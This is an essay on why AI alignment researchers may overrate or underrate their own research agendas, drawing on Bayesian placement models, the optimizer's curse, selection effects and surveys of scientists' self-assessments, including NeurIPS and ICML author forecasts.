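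This experiment is closer to an alignment researcher's situation than the others, because the students were judging a team's prospects and not only their own. But they had belonged to the team for a few minutes, while a researcher may have spent ten years on her agenda, and longer loyalties may work differently. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study of more than 1,000 football fans, 93% of whom predicted that their favourite team would win its next match. They caution that this may not be wishful thinking, since what fans know about a team can make them both support it and expect it to do well. The same problem arises with agendas that researchers have chosen themselves.

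### A model with no bias towards oneself

People can misplace themselves even if they think carefully about everyone and want only to be accurate. The model by Moore and Healy shows how. It starts with what a person expects before she sees any evidence, which statisticians call her prior. Evidence then moves her estimate towards the truth, but only part of the way, because she knows that the evidence contains errors. On average,

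estimate = prior + weight × (truth − prior).

The weight is between 0 and 1, and it is larger when her evidence is more informative about what she is estimating. It is therefore larger for her own agenda than for other agendas.

In the original model, a person's only evidence about others comes from her own results. Consider an alignment researcher in that position whose work is going well. Alignment research may have become easier for everybody, her agenda may be especially good, or she may have misread a lucky result. Suppose that conditions common to all agendas account for 50% of the variation in what she observes, the merits of her own agenda for 40%, and error for 10%. Then 90% of the variation reflects something true about her own agenda, so she should give her evidence a weight of 0.9 when she estimates its progress. Only 50% reflects conditions that other agendas share, so she should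 give the same evidence a weight of 0.5 when she estimates theirs.

Now suppose she rates progress from 0 to 100 and began by expecting 40 for every agenda. If the true figure turns out to be 60 for all of them, her average estimates are

own agenda: 40 + 0.9 × (60 − 40) = 58, and
other agendas: 40 + 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 50.

She rates her own agenda 8 points too high relative to the others, which is overplacement. But she hasn't overestimated it, since her estimate of 58 is below the actual 60. Her error is mostly in how she rates the other agendas, because she has too little evidence of their progress.

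If the true figure is 20 for all of them, the estimates become

own agenda: 40 + 0.9 × (20 − 40) = 22, and
other agendas: 40 + 0.5 × (20 − 40) = 30.

She now ranks her own agenda 8 points too low, which is underplacement, even though she slightly overestimates its progress. She knows how badly her own work has gone and assumes that the others have done somewhat better. The size of the error is the difference between the two weights times the distance between the truth and the prior. If she learned enough about other agendas to give them a weight of 0.8, the error would shrink from 8 points to 2 in either direction.

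Errors of this size matter most when agendas are close together. In the good case, if her own agenda's true progress were 52 and everyone else's were 60, she would estimate hers at about 51 and theirs at 50, and so rank her own first. In the bad case, she would rank her own behind the others even if it had reached 28 and they were only at 20. A funder who followed her advice would choose the wrong agenda both times, but the mistake would benefit her only in the good case.

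Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. The students estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and were paid more for accurate estimates. Before seeing the questions, they expected both scores to be about 5.4.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Average overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.9 | 8.6 | +0.5 |
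| Medium | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Hard | 0.7 | 1.5 | −1.4 |

The last column corrects for actual differences between a student's score and the other person's. As the model predicts, students overplaced themselves on easy quizzes and underplaced themselves on hard ones. Those who were less certain about the other person's score made larger errors of placement. Students didn't get noticeably better at placing themselves over the 18 quizzes, although they learned the real scores after each one, which is what one would expect if they were already using their evidence reasonably.

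The model can explain why people estimate other people's scores badly, which egocentrism in making comparisons can't. But some studies find larger errors when people compare themselves with others directly than when they give two separate estimates. The model doesn't account for that, so it doesn't replace egocentrism and focalism. Moore and Healy also accept that motives have real effects, which their theory leaves out. A survey in which researchers score each agenda separately may therefore avoid some of the error that comes with ranking them, but not the part that comes from knowing less about other people's work.

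### Failures that outsiders don't see

A researcher's evidence about other agendas is limited, and it probably makes them look better than they are, because researchers tend to publish their successes and leave many failures unpublished. But she sees all the failures in her own group, including experiments that nobody wrote up.

Suppose every group runs ten projects, four of which succeed, and publishes all four successes but only two of the six failures. A researcher will see a success rate of 40% in her own group but 67% (four of six) in another group's papers. If she takes the papers at face value, she will think the other agenda is doing much better than hers.

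Suppose a researcher's own group and another group each succeed in four of six projects, but she reads only half of the other group's papers. She might see two successes and one failure, which is still a 67% success rate, so the two agendas would look equally good if she judged by the share of projects that work. But if she counted successes, she would find four in her own group and two in the other, and her own agenda would look better. The claim that researchers overrate their own agenda because they see few gains elsewhere assumes that they judge by the number of successes.

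To add the filter to the worked example, suppose she now judges other agendas by their papers, which make their progress look 20 points better than it is. She gives this evidence the same weight of 0.5 and doesn't correct for the slant. If true progress is 60, the papers suggest 80, so her estimate for the other agendas is 40 + 0.5 × (80 − 40) = 60. The table shows how far above or below the others she rates her own agenda when all agendas have made equal progress.

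| True progress of every agenda | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −8 | −18 |
| 40 | 0 | −10 |
| 60 | +8 | −2 |
| 80 | +16 | +6 |

With these figures, she overplaces her own agenda only if true progress is above 65. Without the filter, she would overplace it if true progress were above 40. The filter matters less if she remembers that other groups have failures too and lowers her estimate to account for them.

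The filter may also be weaker in alignment research than in fields where journals are the main source of news. Researchers publish objections to each other's agendas on public forums, and some groups report their own failures, as Redwood did with its injury classifier. But researchers can know about a failure without fully counting it against their agenda. Redwood's team, for example, blamed much of its failure on things it could fix. A researcher who excuses her own group's failures this way, but not those she reads about elsewhere, can overrate her agenda despite having seen all the evidence against it.

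### Does closeness make researchers gloomy?

Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum argue that alignment researchers are too pessimistic because they work so closely on the problem. Researchers struggle with it every day and often feel confused or stuck, so they are gloomier than the general public. But work at the edge of knowledge usually feels like this, even shortly before a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright reportedly thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he and his brother achieved it.

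This fits the bad case in the model, in which a researcher sees her own difficulties much more clearly than other people's. She might then suspect that another agenda is more promising, while its researchers suspect the same of hers. It also fits the effect of the publication filter, since researchers don't publish every difficulty they run into.

But the argument compares researchers with the public, so it concerns how hopeful researchers are about alignment as a whole, not how they rank the agendas. The forum discussion includes a joke about a retreat where the researchers fell into two groups, those who thought most AI safety research was useless and those who thought all of it was. Members of the first group could easily have made an exception for their own work. Pessimists may also be more likely to become alignment researchers, in which case the work may not have made them gloomy.

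### Which way the error goes

If researchers observe their own agenda better than others, they should tend to overplace it when alignment research as a whole goes better than they expected, and underplace it when it goes worse. When it goes as expected, having thin evidence about other agendas produces no error on average by itself. Unpublished failures push towards underplacement in all three cases. The experiments on direct comparison also produce both kinds of error, but which one occurs depends on whether people think their own performance is good or bad, not necessarily on what they expected beforehand.

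How researchers rank their own agenda may therefore depend a great deal on the question they have in mind. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, found that people tend to overrate their chances of common events relative to the average person's and underrate their chances of rare ones. Small gains are common in an active agenda, so a researcher who is asked about progress may think that hers has made more than most. Solving alignment would be a rare event for any agenda, so if she is asked about that, she may think of the obstacles she knows and conclude that another agenda has a better chance. She could rank her agenda too high on progress and too low on prospects, but if she inferred its prospects from its progress, she would rank it too high on both.

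It is hard to tell which case alignment research is in, because the news has been mixed. Leike reports both clear gains from training and little headway on hard-to-check tasks. The difficulty of alignment doesn't settle the matter either, because the model's result depends on how the work goes relative to expectations. With the same weights as before, suppose every agenda's true progress is 20. A researcher who had expected 10 would put her own agenda at 19 and the others at 15. A colleague who had expected 40 would put his own at 22 and the others at 30. She would overplace her agenda and he would underplace his, even though they were working on the same hard problem with equally good evidence.

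## How choosing an agenda biases the chooser's estimate

A researcher may already rate her agenda above the others when she chooses it, before she has seen any of its progress. Somebody who thinks debate is hopeless is unlikely to take a job on it, so most people working on debate thought well of it beforehand. They would rate it more highly than other researchers do even if everyone saw the same results from every agenda. This selection effect is the main alternative to the explanation that researchers overrate their agenda because they watch its gains closely.

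### The optimizer's curse

People who pick the best-looking option tend to overestimate it, even if they judge every option without bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. For example, a newcomer to alignment might be choosing between five equally good agendas. The errors in her estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. She will join the agenda with the highest estimate, which is usually one she has overrated. On average, that estimate will be 1.16 points too high.

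The overestimate grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the one chosen |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If everyone in the field chose this way, each researcher would rate her own agenda 1.16 points too high. Her five errors average zero, so she would rate the other four agendas about 0.29 points too low (1.16 ÷ 4). The own-agenda difference would therefore be about 1.45 points before anyone started work.

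The proof that the chosen option can't be underestimated on average is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Call the option she picks P and the option that is truly best B. Her estimate of P is at least as high as her estimate of B, or she would have picked B. The true value of P is at most the true value of B. Therefore

estimate of P − true value of P ≥ estimate of B − true value of B.

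The right-hand side averages zero if her estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side can't average less than zero.

The curse is weaker when some options are better than others, because the chooser is then more likely to pick the best one on its merits than because of an error in her estimate. With three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, she picks the best 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 points on average, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

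The bias is also weaker when errors affect every agenda alike. A newcomer who is wrong about how many years remain before very capable AI arrives may be too hopeful about all five agendas, but that won't make her join one rather than another. The bias is stronger when errors help one agenda and hurt its competitor. If she wrongly believes that future models will always reason in readable text, she may overrate monitoring that text and underrate interpretability.

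### Shrinking the estimate

The remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and move it towards what one would expect of a typical agenda. Smith and Winkler recommend doing this with Bayesian statistics. The rule has the same form as the one in Moore and Healy's model:

corrected estimate = prior average + weight × (raw estimate − prior average), where

weight = variance of true merit ÷ (variance of true merit + variance of error).

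If all agendas are equally good, their true merit has no variance, so the weight is zero. The newcomer's corrected estimates then all equal the common average, and the 1.16-point error disappears.

In a more realistic case, the agendas differ in merit. Suppose the variance of true merit is 1, the same as the variance of her errors, so the weight is 0.5. The highest of her five raw estimates will now be about 1.64 points above the prior average. Halving that gap gives 0.82, which is how much better than average her chosen agenda really is in the long run. She still joins the same agenda, but she no longer overestimates it on average.

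The correction can change her choice if she knows some agendas better than others. Suppose a new agenda looks 2 points better than average, but she has so little evidence about it that her estimate gets a weight of only 0.3. Its corrected score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. An older agenda that looks 1 point better than average, with a weight of 0.8, gets a corrected score of 0.8 and now ranks higher.

Ben-Haim objects that the researcher needs some basis for her prior. If she assumes that true merit has a variance of 1 but the agendas are equally good, she will halve her estimates when she should discard them, and will still overrate her choice by 0.58 points. Few alignment agendas have finished, so nobody has good data on how much they differ in merit.

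Researchers can rate their own agenda higher than colleagues do even after correcting their estimates perfectly. Suppose a colleague examines the newcomer's chosen agenda independently, with errors of the same size, and corrects his estimate by the same rule. The agenda's true value is on average 0.82 points above the prior average, but his evidence also gets a weight of 0.5, so his estimate will on average be only 0.41 points above it. Her estimate is right on average, while his is too low because he doesn't know what she found. A survey would record the gap between them, and a reader might easily conclude that she overrates her agenda.

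### Different starting points

These two could settle their disagreement by comparing views. If they started from the same prior and trusted each other's reasoning, he would have reason to raise his estimate because she chose the agenda, and she would have reason to lower hers because he was unenthusiastic. People who start from different priors may change their estimates less readily, because each can attribute the other's view to the other's prior.

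The economist Eric Van den Steen's 2004 paper, *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, assumes that everyone reasons correctly from their own prior and chooses the action they think is most likely to succeed. The invented figures below illustrate this with three researchers, each of whom has joined the agenda they rate highest.

| Researcher's own agenda | Chance for interpretability | Chance for debate | Chance for agent foundations |
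|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Debate | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Agent foundations | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each of the three researchers gives their own agenda a 30% chance, and the other two give it 15% on average. The interpretability researcher thinks her colleague in debate overrates debate by 10 percentage points and her colleague in agent foundations overrates agent foundations by 20. Both of them think she overrates interpretability. None of the three has made a mistake in reasoning or seen more of one agenda than another.

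The figures don't show who is wrong. If each agenda's real chance is 20%, all three researchers overestimate their own by 10 points. If interpretability's real chance is 30%, its researcher is right and the other two underrate it. *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005) summarizes Van den Steen's model, in which the optimism grows when opinions differ more and when there are more projects to choose from. Alignment has many agendas and little agreement about them, so the model predicts a large gap there.

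The model also predicts that people will blame failure on circumstances and credit success to their choice. Say the interpretability researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that her method is sound, while an outsider says 40%. They agree that an experiment has an even chance of working if the method is sound and no chance if it isn't. After each failed experiment, Bayes' rule gives these figures for the chance that the method is sound:

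| Failed experiments | Researcher | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 33% | 8% |

After one failure, the researcher thinks bad luck is the more likely cause, while the outsider thinks the method is. She looks to him as if she is making excuses, as Redwood's team did to a sceptic, but both have updated correctly, and their views eventually converge. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), an earlier version of the argument, also describes how such biases hinder learning.

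A critic can question whether the researcher should keep her original prior. If she began with 80% because the first alignment researcher she met happened to work on interpretability, she has reason to trust that prior less, since she would probably have felt just as sure of debate if that person had worked on debate. If her 80% came from long experience with similar methods, she has more reason to keep it. Van den Steen's model takes the priors as given, so it can show that people who disagree may all be reasoning well, but not that their priors deserve any confidence.

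People may differ in their standards as well as in their forecasts. In Santos-Pinto and Sobel's example, a city driver who thinks parking matters most practises parking and judges other drivers by how well they park. Someone in a cold climate practises driving on ice and judges others by that. Both can truthfully say they are better than most by their own standard. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may think that alignment requires knowing what a model is computing, and rate debate lower because it doesn't explain this. A debate researcher may care most about supervising answers that people can't check, which interpretability doesn't yet do. In this case the two researchers disagree about what matters most, and forecasting either agenda's success wouldn't settle that disagreement.

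### Forgetting that other people chose too

A researcher who remembers how carefully she chose her agenda may take her choice as evidence that it is better, even though researchers on other agendas also compared their options and chose what seemed best to them. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports a mistake of this kind in an experiment on why so many people start businesses that fail.

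Over many rounds, groups of a dozen or more students decided whether to enter a market in which the number of winning places varied from two to eight. The highest-ranked entrants filled those places and shared $50, with more for higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. Ranks depended on chance in half the rounds and on how well the students did on a later quiz or puzzles in the other half. With four places and nine entrants, the entrants as a group would break even, because the five losers would lose the same $50 that the winners gained.

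Camerer and Lovallo recruited some groups in the usual way. They told students in the other groups beforehand that people who were good at trivia could earn more, so these students had volunteered for a contest of skill. In both kinds of group, more students entered when skill decided the ranks than when chance did, but the increase was much larger among the volunteers. The volunteers who entered made money on average when chance decided the ranks but lost money when skill did, which means that in the skill contests there were on average more than five entrants too many.

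The students also forecast how many others would enter. Many entrants expected the group to lose money overall but thought they would do better than the others. The volunteers seem to have forgotten that everyone else in the room had also come because they thought they were good at trivia. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect.

Two things limit how far the result applies to research agendas. People may prefer betting on their own skill to betting on chance, so entering doesn't prove that they overrate that skill. The result also depends on how hard the contest looks. *Overconfidence*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, describes a later experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered industries that looked easy and too few entered industries that looked hard. Alignment looks hard to most people, so the field as a whole may not attract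 too many entrants. But a newcomer to the field still has to pick an agenda, and can forget that other researchers picked theirs just as carefully.

### The case of philosophy of religion

One group of specialists in philosophy disagrees sharply with the rest of the profession. In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked philosophers whether they believed in God.

| Group | Accept or lean towards theism | Accept or lean towards atheism |
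|---|---|---|
| All respondents in the main sample | 14.6% | 72.8% |
| Specialists in philosophy of religion | 72.3% | 19.1% |
| Specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy | 29.4% | 41.1% |

The survey included only 47 specialists in philosophy of religion, but the difference is far too large to be chance. In the 2020 survey, 69.5% of specialists in the field were theists.

One explanation is that these philosophers have studied the arguments for God's existence more closely than anyone else, and the arguments may be better than other philosophers realise. The other is selection, since religious students have more reason to specialise in the subject. *Quick Links* (2012), a blog post about a survey by the philosopher Helen De Cruz, reports a debate over whether outsiders should defer to the specialists. The main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias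 could explain the specialists' views. Some who favour selection also say that studying the subject tends to make people less religious. If they are right, the specialists were even more religious when they started, so selection accounts for more than the whole gap between them and other philosophers.

Specialists in medieval philosophy are twice as likely as other philosophers to be theists, but this doesn't settle the matter. Many of them also study arguments for God's existence, often out of interest in history, and the arguments may have persuaded some of them. Religious students may also find medieval philosophy appealing, though less so than philosophy of religion.

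Selection may have shaped the majority's view too. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that specialists are the relevant experts, if anyone is, and that selection effects have made today's profession unrepresentative. Similarly, alignment researchers who gave interpretability a low rating and chose other agendas are as much a selected group as those who joined it, so the average opinion of outsiders isn't a neutral standard for judging insiders.

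Selection is probably weaker in alignment than the analogy suggests. Many theists believed in God long before they read any philosophy, but few people favor an alignment agenda before they study the field. Newcomers to alignment often take whatever job or supervisor they can find. If half of them chose their agenda for reasons unrelated to its merits, the 1.45-point difference in the five-agenda example would fall to about 0.73.

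In *The Quality of Expertise*, Van Wesep (2016) argues that policy makers should expect experts to be biased, because people research a question only if they think the research will be fruitful. Even if people are right on average about how useful their work would be, those who go ahead will be the more optimistic ones. A funder who asks only interpretability researchers about interpretability therefore misses the views of people who considered joining the field and decided against it.

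### After joining

Joining an agenda gives a researcher new reasons to think well of it that don't depend on how the work is going. She may have spent five years learning methods that would be of little use elsewhere. That can be a good reason to stay, but it is more comfortable to believe she is staying because her agenda is the best. Her reputation gives her another motive, since people know her for her past claims about the agenda, and she would have to take some of them back if she came to think less of it.

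*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) gives an economic account of why some optimism might last. People enjoy looking forward to success, and a small error in their beliefs does little harm to their decisions. In a simple version, being too optimistic by an amount x adds bx to a researcher's well-being through enjoyment and takes away cx² through worse decisions. Her best amount of excess optimism is then b/(2c), which is always above zero. When a funder or the public bears part of the harm from her decisions, c is smaller for her and her preferred bias is larger.

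Colleagues and funders can have a similar influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often work, live and socialise together. Much of the non-profit money comes from a few donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

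This is evidence that social pressure can affect which agendas grow, but it doesn't show that researchers favour their own. If a whole community admires interpretability, people who work on debate may overrate interpretability too, and the own-agenda difference could still be zero. Social pressure produces an own-agenda difference only if each agenda has its own circle of like-minded colleagues. Large laboratories and shared offices bring together people who work on different agendas, but people on the same project probably still talk mostly to each other.

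Some people may also join an agenda without believing in it much. Transformer quotes a paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe that jokes about the attractions of mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A student who joins for these reasons might come to share her colleagues' enthusiasm, which would then be due more to their influence than to selection. Organisations can also resist such influences, as Google DeepMind did when it pulled back from some of its own work on mechanistic interpretability.

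### Telling selection from visibility

Selection, visibility and commitment would each lead some researchers to rate their own agenda highly, so a survey at a single date can't show which of them explains the ratings. The three explanations predict different changes in ratings over time.

| Observation | If choice causes the gap | If visibility causes it | If commitment causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
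| Ratings on the day people join | The gap is already there | No gap | Little or no gap |
| Ratings some years later | The gap tends to shrink as evidence arrives | It grows when work goes better than expected and can reverse when it goes worse | It grows even when the news is poor |
| People assigned to agendas at random | No gap | A gap appears, in a direction that depends on the news | A gap in favour of their own agenda appears |
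| People given full reports on other agendas | Little change | The gap shrinks | Little change |

A study comparing researchers' ratings before and after they join an agenda would have to follow the same people. Comparing veterans with newcomers would be misleading because disappointed researchers leave. If half the recruits lose faith and leave, those who remain will look more enthusiastic than the average recruit, even if none of them has become more hopeful. The study should also ask people to rate every agenda, not how sure they are of their ratings. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) shows that people who reason correctly from different priors can overestimate the precision of their estimates, and that this overestimate can grow as they get more data. A veteran could therefore become surer of her rating without raising it.

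Researchers who switch agendas can help distinguish selection, visibility and commitment if they record their ratings often enough. If selection matters, a researcher who moves from interpretability to debate should start to prefer debate before she moves. If visibility matters, her rating of debate should also respond more to its results once she sees them every day. If she suddenly thinks less of interpretability after leaving, without having learned anything new about it, commitment is the likelier explanation. But switchers are unusual. Many leave because their old agenda disappointed them, and people who stay might react differently to the same news.

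Random assignment would be the cleanest test. A training programme could ask applicants to name two agendas that they rate about equally and would be equally happy to work on, then assign them one by coin toss. Selection couldn't explain any average gap that later appeared between their ratings of the assigned agenda and the other one. Half the participants could also get regular, detailed reports on the agenda they weren't assigned, including its failures. If their ratings of the two agendas stayed closer together than those of the other half, lack of information would be at least part of the cause. Participants would need to give their ratings in private, so that they didn't feel pressure to praise their supervisor's agenda.

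In their trivia experiment, Krizan and Windschitl randomly assigned students to teams, but only for a few minutes. A trial with alignment researchers would have to last long enough for them to see real progress or failure, and perhaps to become reluctant to leave their agenda.

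## How scientists rate their own work and their own field

Nobody seems to have run a trial of that kind. But scientists have rated themselves, their papers and their fields in several large surveys, and some of the ratings can be checked against what happened.

### Good research practice in Sweden

In autumn 2022 Statistics Sweden, a government agency, sent a survey to 33,290 researchers and PhD students at the country's state-funded universities, and 11,050 replied. Respondents read eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research and judging other people's work fairly. They then rated how closely they followed good practice compared with others in their field, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "as much as other researchers". They used the same scale to rate how closely researchers in their field followed it compared with researchers in other fields.

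| Comparison | Better | The same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves against others in their field | 44% | 55% | 1% |
| Their field against other fields | 29% | 63% | 8% |

The average answers were 4.65 for themselves and 4.31 for their field.

Most of the researchers in the first row could be right, even though the result looks absurd. Suppose 99 of 100 researchers have never invented any data and one has done it 100 times. The average is one invention per researcher, so 99 of them can truthfully say they are better than average. Serious misconduct may well be this uneven. A researcher who has never invented data also knows this about herself but can't be sure about her colleagues, so she has some reason to rate herself above a typical colleague.

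The second row is harder to explain this way. A few badly behaved fields could pull down the overall average and leave most fields above it, but researchers in those few fields would then have to rate them below the others. In all 38 subfields with enough respondents to analyse, the average rating was above the midpoint, although in 16 the difference could be due to chance. So either the fields behave about equally well and many researchers overrate their own, or some fields behave worse and their members haven't noticed.

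Respondents may also have rated themselves more favourably than they really believed, because it is awkward to admit to breaking ethical rules more than colleagues do just after reading a list of them. Two-thirds of those invited didn't reply, and those who did may not have been typical. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*, a survey of researchers who experiment on live animals, has similar problems. 44% of respondents said that their latest paper reported assigning animals to groups at random, whereas reviews of published papers generally find this in about 27%. The respondents may have overrated their own papers, or careful researchers may have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire.

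The Swedish survey is good evidence that people can favour their whole field as well as themselves, though the effect for the field was about half as large. But it covered researchers' conduct rather than their progress, and an interpretability researcher could think her colleagues unusually honest while still believing that research on debate is advancing faster. Telling the truth is also easy for most people, and people tend to rank themselves too high relative to others on easy tasks.

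### Predicting whether a paper will be accepted

Forecasts about papers are closer to forecasts about agendas, and they can be checked against a definite outcome. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022) surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. A few days after the deadline, they asked respondents for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. They told respondents in the question that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years.

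NeurIPS authors estimated the chance that their own papers would be accepted. Their median estimate was 70%, in a year when the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. About half the estimates were 75% or higher, and more than one in twenty authors said they were certain of acceptance. Estimates of up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level, papers with higher estimates were no more likely to be accepted.

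More experienced authors didn't forecast acceptance much better. Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors whom the conference had invited to review averaged 0.36, and those it had invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every paper.

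Papers compete for a limited number of conference places, so these forecasts imply a comparison. Authors who had just read the 21% figure can hardly have thought that NeurIPS accepted most papers. Perhaps they believed their own paper was far better than the typical submission. Or perhaps they judged their paper good and didn't use the figure, much as Kahneman's colleagues carried on with their curriculum after hearing how other teams had fared. In that case they moved from an absolute judgement to a relative one without noticing, and the argument about alignment researchers depends on that step. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

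It is a little surprising that authors overrate their chances of acceptance, because people in the experiments on comparison usually underrated their chances of rare events, and acceptance is fairly rare. The reason may be that authors submit the papers they think are good enough and, like the volunteers in Camerer and Lovallo's market game, forget that everyone else did the same. Researchers who chose an agenda because it looked promising may likewise forget that others chose theirs for the same reason.

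The responses covered only about 27% of the possible author-paper pairs. Those papers did about as well as the rest, so the respondents weren't unusually weak or strong authors, but some may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked. A more serious gap here is that nobody predicted how other people's papers would do. Authors might have given a stranger's paper 70% too, if they had read it as closely as their own.

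Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors how the reviews had changed their opinion of their papers. For papers that NeurIPS later rejected, authors reported a higher opinion of their work in more than 30% of responses. Only 12% of eligible authors answered this question, but the result is a reason not to assume that outside criticism lowers authors' opinions of their work.

### Ranking one's own papers

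Authors with more than one submission also ranked their papers by scientific contribution. They can't inflate these rankings in the same way, because moving one paper up moves another down. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time.

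That is a lot of disagreement between people who know the work equally well and have much the same stake in it. If every pair of papers had a correct order, and each co-author independently found it 80% of the time, they would disagree in

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases.

Co-authors probably share some mistakes because they talk to each other, so each may be right less than 80% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect there may be no objectively correct order. NeurIPS's own judgements were unreliable too. It sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them.

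This much noise makes individual disagreements about agendas hard to interpret. If an interpretability researcher ranks her agenda above debate and an outsider ranks it below, one of them may be biased, but two unbiased people could easily disagree about something so difficult. Bias would be detectable only if many researchers consistently ranked their own agendas higher than outsiders did.

Noisy rankings can still be useful, and organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, have tried to use them. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected rankings of 2,592 submissions from 1,342 authors. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked first and 26% of those they ranked last. Authors also estimated how likely reviewers were to score their lowest-ranked paper at least as high as their highest-ranked one. Their average estimate was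 37%, but reviewers did so 42% of the time. The authors were slightly too sure of their rankings, but their error of about 5 percentage points was much smaller than that of NeurIPS authors, who overestimated their chances of acceptance by about 40 points. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ in other ways.

The experiment tested a method that changes reviewers' scores to fit the author's ranking while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Suppose reviewers give four papers scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third paper is better than the second. The method replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

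To see whether this improved the scores, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. Authors therefore know something about their papers that a single reviewer misses. A conference that already averages three or four reviews would probably gain less, because averaging has already removed some of the noise.

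Authors' rankings also predicted which papers other researchers would cite. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted citations over the next 16 months. Papers that authors had ranked first received 20 on average, twice as many as those they had ranked last. Reviewers' scores predicted citations less well, and the differences they predicted could have been due to chance. A few highly cited papers raised the averages considerably, though. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those ranked first and 6 for those ranked last. The result held when the team excluded self-citations, but authors may also have promoted their favourites more.

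ICML 2026 was the first ICML conference to use the rankings in its decisions. As Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, the organisers adjusted the scores and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, which papers' scores had changed most. They didn't say whether the scores had gone up or down, so a chair could look for a careless review without learning which papers the authors preferred. The conference also included a randomised experiment. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expected to report findings later in the year.

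That experiment matters because authors may rank their papers differently when the rankings have consequences. A professor might put a graduating student's paper first to help the student get a job. In 2023, when the rankings had no consequences, 59% of authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if the conference used it.

All of these rankings compare an author's papers only with each other. A funder might reasonably trust an interpretability researcher to say which of her three projects is most promising, even if she overrates all three. But her ranking would not help the funder choose between the best of them and a project on debate.

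### Shares of the credit

Researchers also judge themselves against others when they divide credit for joint work. *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (Ross and Sicoly, 1979) opens with two collaborators deciding who contributed more and should be first author, when both often feel that they should. *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about co-authors of scientific papers. When team members each state their own share of the work, the shares tend to add up to more than 100%.

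PsyPost describes a study in which 699 MBA students estimated how much of their study group's work they had done. The claimed shares added up to more than 100%, and to over 140% in groups of eight or more. The researchers found similar overclaiming among academic authors.

People can overestimate their share of a team's work without being vain, because they are present for all of their own work but see only some of their colleagues', and they probably find their own easier to remember. Suppose four people do equal amounts of work, and each remembers all of her own contributions but only two-thirds of each colleague's. For every 3 contributions of her own, she will remember 2 from each of the other three, so she will claim 3 out of 9, or 33%, when her real share is 25%.

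| Team size | Real share | Share each person claims | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 120% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 133% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 18% | 141% |

The total grows with the size of the team because each person forgets the work of more colleagues. A recall rate of two-thirds gives roughly the figure for the large study groups, though other explanations could also fit.

If memory explains why people claim too much credit, they should also claim too much blame. Ross and Sicoly found some evidence of this among married couples, who overclaimed responsibility for causing arguments as well as for doing housework. They overclaimed less for the arguments, so a wish to look good may also play a part.

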